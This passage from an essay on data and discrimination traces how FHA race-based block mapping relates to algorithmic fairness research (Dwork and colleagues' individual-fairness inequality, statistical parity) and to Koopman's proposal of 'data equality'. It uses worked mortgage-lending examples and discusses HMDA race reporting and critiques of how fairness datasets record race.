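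The FHA may have been different, since it used race more and had its own data. In the three cities where economists examined its loans, it insured mortgages in essentially the same pattern before and after the HOLC drew its maps. The FHA's block surveys recorded race, and Fishback and colleagues describe July 1935 instructions for a map based on "rent and race". Mapmakers were to mark every block where at least 10 percent of households were not white and join groups of four or more such blocks into a non-white area. They grouped the remaining blocks by average rent.

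With a threshold like this, the rule for recording race could change the map. The imaginary block described earlier was 5 percent "Negro" under the handbook's rule, so a mapmaker would have left it unmarked. If the handbook had counted live-in servants, the figure would have been exactly 10 percent and he would have marked the block. But the form makes this difference only together with the 10 percent threshold, and the mark would have harmed the residents only if the FHA or a lender acted on it.

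To isolate the effect of the race box, a researcher would have to compare similar cities whose surveys differed only in whether or how they recorded race. None of these studies does this. Even the case of Baltimore, which had no block survey, can't show how many more families the FHA turned away in cities that had one.

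## Algorithmic fairness and Koopman's case for data equality

If most Black neighbourhoods would have received a D from officials who knew nobody's race, then deleting the race question from a form won't end redlining. Computer scientists working on algorithmic fairness reached the same conclusion about automated lending. Their field defines fairness to groups or individuals and measures whether automated procedures achieve it. Koopman thinks this goal is too narrow, but the field's tools are good at detecting redlining and are more definite than anything he has proposed.

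### Redlining without a race field

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, treat redlining as a case of "redundant encoding", in which some other fact about people indicates their race almost as well as a race field would. A lender can then stop recording race and still discriminate by using the other fact.

Suppose 500 Black and 500 white people apply to a bank for mortgages, all with the same income, savings and repayment record. Because the city is segregated, 450 of the Black applicants and 50 of the white ones live in an eastern postcode, and the rest live in a western one. The bank deletes race from its files and refuses everyone in the eastern postcode. This rejects 90 percent of the Black applicants and 10 percent of the white ones, without anyone at the bank needing to know an applicant's race.

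Fairness researchers can measure what is wrong with this. One test, statistical parity, requires the same approval rate for both groups, and here the rates are 10 and 90 percent. Dwork and colleagues prefer a test that compares individuals. Somebody first sets a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between every two applicants, from 0 if they are alike for the purposes of the loan to 1 if they are completely different. If *M*(*x*) is applicant *x*'s chance of approval, the bank must make sure that

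|*M*(*x*) − *M*(*y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

Two applicants with identical finances on opposite sides of the postcode boundary are at distance 0, so the bank owes them the same chance. Instead, it gives one a chance of 0 and the other a chance of 1, the largest possible breach. The bank may pursue any goal within the limit set by the distances, and a computer can efficiently find the policy that best serves that goal. Dwork and colleagues want the distances to be public, and they expect a regulator to impose them or a civil rights organisation to propose them.

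Dwork and colleagues have a good reason for not relying on statistical parity. When applicants' qualifications vary, a bank could approve half of each group but choose the white borrowers carefully and the Black borrowers at random. More of the Black borrowers would default, and the bank could use those defaults to justify lending to fewer Black applicants. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, the phrase Helper used about redlining in 1969. The bank would fail their own test, because a well-qualified Black applicant would have a lower chance of approval than an equally qualified white one.

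### Fair procedures and unequal starts

The approach depends on the distances between people, and Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying them is one of its most challenging parts. Suppose two families earn the same and want the same $200,000 house, and the bank asks everyone for 20 percent down. One family gets the $40,000 from parents who bought their own house with an FHA-insured loan. The other family's parents, whom the FHA shut out, rented all their lives and have nothing to give. If the distance takes savings into account, the families are far apart, and the bank may accept one and refuse the other while applying the same rule to both.

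Koopman used a mortgage algorithm as an example in *Your Data Is Diminishing Your Freedom*, a New York Times interview published online on 20 March 2023 and in the print magazine six days later. He said that a procedure can be fair, in the sense that it doesn't worsen existing inequalities, and still ignore the different opportunities people had beforehand. He called the missing element "openness of opportunity". He wants systems to be "reparative", helping to undo inherited inequalities while keeping the procedure fair.

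These two aims can conflict. If the bank accepts a smaller deposit from the second family because of what happened to the parents, it may refuse a third family with the same savings and a luckier history. Whether that is fair depends on whether family history should affect the distance. Dwork and colleagues allow that it could. They mention college admissions offices that add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students, and their method works equally well with distances adjusted in this way. So algorithmic fairness can accommodate the second family, but somebody must first decide to help it, and that decision can't be derived from the mathematics. Dwork and colleagues also accept that fair decisions by separate institutions may not produce a just society.

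Koopman's criticism applies more strongly to some of the field's other tests. A University of Washington computer science lesson explains "predictive equality", which requires equal false positive rates across groups. In its college admissions example, a false positive is a student whom the model admits but who is labeled "deny" in the historical data. If a bank used the FHA's decisions from the 1930s as its historical data, approving a reliable Black borrower whom the FHA had refused would count as a false positive. A bank could use repayment records instead, but it has none for the people it turned away.

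### Equitable entry and fair processing

Koopman proposes "data equality" in place of algorithmic fairness. In *Data Equals*, Koopman (2025) analyses equal treatment as "Equitable Entry + Fair Processing". Fair processing means measuring everyone's data by the same standard, which is roughly what algorithmic fairness already aims for. Equitable entry means that people enter the data system on equal terms. The two requirements broadly match his division of data systems into formats and algorithms.

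Entry into a data system can be unequal in at least two ways. Some people are left out, such as the groups Koopman describes as missing from the databases that confirm a right to work or to receive state assistance. Others are included under a category that puts them at a disadvantage, as a mixed household was in Box N.

A change to the postcode example shows what this adds. Suppose the bank approves 80 percent of applications from each group, but before anyone applies, a loan officer tells 300 of the 500 Black customers not to bother, much as a loan officer in Chicago told Clyde Ross that no financing was available. The bank then approves 160 of 200 applications from Black customers and 400 of 500 from white customers. The approval rates are equal, but only 32 percent of the Black customers get a mortgage, compared with 80 percent of the white customers. A test of statistical parity would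 reveal the gap if it covered all 1,000 customers, but the bank has no file on the 300 who were discouraged from applying. The loan officer caused the harm, and the data format hid it because the bank creates a record only when somebody applies.

### Format anatomy

Koopman's method for finding such problems is "format anatomy". An analyst examines the fields in a database, the answers each field allows and the assumptions behind them, before asking what any algorithm does with the data.

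*From Galton's Pride to Du Bois's Pursuit* (Koopman 2023) had already suggested some things to look for, including innocent-seeming fields that stand in for politically charged categories. In 1884, Francis Galton, the statistician who founded eugenics, published a book of blank forms for families to record their ancestors' bodies, characters and illnesses. He treated the entries for birthplace and residence as "partial indications" of race. Galton was therefore deliberately using redundant encoding 127 years before Dwork and colleagues warned against it.

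Koopman's example of a more equal format comes from W.E.B. Du Bois, the Black sociologist, who surveyed Black residents of Philadelphia for a book he published in 1899. Like Galton's forms, his questionnaires had fixed questions and blanks for the answers. But while Galton was looking for the influence of heredity, Du Bois also asked about people's social environment and progress, including whether they could read. He found that a sample of Black Philadelphians had a higher literacy rate than five European countries, and one only slightly below Germany's. At the Paris Exposition of 1900, he challenged the idea that race caused Black illiteracy with a chart showing that Black Americans as a whole had a lower illiteracy rate than Romanians, Serbs or Russians.

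Koopman therefore distinguishes pursuing equality with data, as when a lawyer uses statistics to prove discrimination, from pursuing it within data, by designing what the data record. He argues that the first depends on the second. Du Bois did have to collect new data to make his case, but a question about literacy isn't egalitarian in itself, since southern states were then using literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting. A survey Du Bois published in 1904, which Koopman mentions only briefly, is a better example. Du Bois asked people in Georgia how they perceived the criminal justice system and reported the answers by race. Unlike arrest figures, which record what the police did, the survey included what the people subject to the police thought of it.

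The main present-day case in *Data Equals* is AI for personalised learning. Such software adapts its teaching to a "learner model", a set of recorded characteristics for each student. In *Becoming Data Equals*, an admiring review of the book, Botes (2026) explains that Koopman finds that these models describe each student as a separate unit, with little room for what students do together. Some models still include "learning styles", a category with weak scientific support. Many also rely on past grades and test scores, so a student from a poor school can receive different opportunities because of earlier results, do worse again, and give the software more evidence for the same treatment. Koopman would prefer software that records and supports collaboration. He objects to more than unequal results, because he thinks democratic equality depends on whether people can relate to one another as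 equals, which he believes students should learn to do at school.

Koopman also thinks citizens can contest formats more easily than algorithms. He told the Times that algorithms "feel pretty intractable", but that anyone can join a debate about whether a database should store people's race, or whether schools and hospitals need different rules about gender data. He sees no reason why governments can't regulate data technology as they regulate medicines. His claim that formats are easier to contest is plausible for forms that people fill in themselves, but less so for a learner model, whose fields a student may never see, or for the block maps of the 1930s. The results of an algorithm can also be easy to argue about, since people can object to the bank's refusal rates of 90 and 10 percent without reading its code.

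### Recording race to detect discrimination

American mortgage law already requires lenders to record race for the sake of equality. According to Banking Exchange's *CFPB gives some mortgage lenders reporting choice*, federal credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about race unless the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 (HMDA) requires it. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, said in a 2026 notice that one purpose of the HMDA data is to identify "possible discriminatory lending patterns". Lenders must report denied and withdrawn applications as well as the loans they made. NCRC, a coalition that campaigns for fair lending, defends the collection and notes that it covers borrowers' race, ethnicity and sex.

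Orrick's *CFPB announces 2025 HMDA mortgage lending data now available* (2026) reports that about 4,768 lenders filed loan-level data for 2025. The CFPB released the data in March 2026 after altering it to protect privacy. Small lenders are exempt, which for 2026 means banks and credit unions with assets of $59 million or less, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB adjusts HMDA asset exemption threshold* (2026).

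With such records, a regulator could discover the 90 and 10 percent refusal rates even though the bank's algorithm never used race. Dwork and colleagues foresaw this use of their framework, in which an auditor tests for fairness with data that the algorithm doesn't have. But the records would still omit the 300 customers whom the loan officer discouraged, because they never applied.

The 2005 edition of Fannie Mae's Form 1004, the standard appraisal form, had no box for race and carried a printed note that the racial make-up of the neighbourhood was not an appraisal factor. An appraiser who obeys the note can still pass on old discrimination by basing a valuation on recent sales nearby.

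### Whether fairness research neglected formats

In his 2022 article, Koopman complained that research on data politics focused almost entirely on algorithms. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, had already made a similar complaint about their own field, which they found "largely silent" on racial categories. Koopman was therefore right about the gap, but his article doesn't cite their paper. They credited earlier exceptions, including Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who had tested face-analysis software by skin tone because they considered racial labels too unstable.

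Hanna and colleagues' most telling example is the dispute over COMPAS, the best known in the field. COMPAS is a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black and white defendants received high scores at different rates, and the company behind COMPAS reanalysed the data to defend it. Both sides used race labels from a Florida sheriff's office. One of the ProPublica journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he didn't know how the county had classified people. Researchers had argued for years about whether COMPAS was fair without knowing how the data they tested it with was made.

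The same problem affects mortgage records. Hanna and colleagues distinguish the race people choose on a form from the race others take them to be, and consider the second better for studying discrimination. Mortgage applicants usually report their own race. If a loan officer turns away a woman because he takes her to be Black, but she ticked "White", she will appear in the data as a rejected white applicant.

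Koopman also distrusts the field because, as he said in the interview, much of the focus on algorithms comes from institutes that big technology companies fund or helped to start. He compared this to oil companies paying for research on environmental regulation. He has a point about the funding, since all five researchers behind *Fairness Through Awareness* worked on it at Microsoft Research, as staff or visitors. But Hanna and her three co-authors were at Google when they published their criticism, so corporate employment doesn't reliably keep researchers away from the subject he thinks they neglect.

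### The missing criteria

Three academic conferences scheduled panels on *Data Equals* for March and April 2026, according to Koopman's website. Botes's review followed in July. She admires the book as a change of perspective but finds its practical criteria "somewhat programmatic". She asks what would distinguish an egalitarian platform for collaborative learning from familiar surveillance under a friendlier name. She also thinks Koopman draws too sharp a contrast between technologies that separate people and those that help them collaborate, since many schools will need both individual support and group work.

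Her criticism applies to mortgages too. A bank wanting to provide equitable entry could not tell from the phrase how much of the missing $40,000 to overlook. Dwork and colleagues' inequality gives a definite answer, but only once someone has set the distances.

Methods from algorithmic fairness can measure some of what Koopman wants. An auditor could recalculate approval rates under a different rule for recording race and see whether the result changes. A regulator could also compare the people who apply with those who might have applied. At the bank with the discouraging loan officer, 40 percent of the Black customers and all of the white customers applied.
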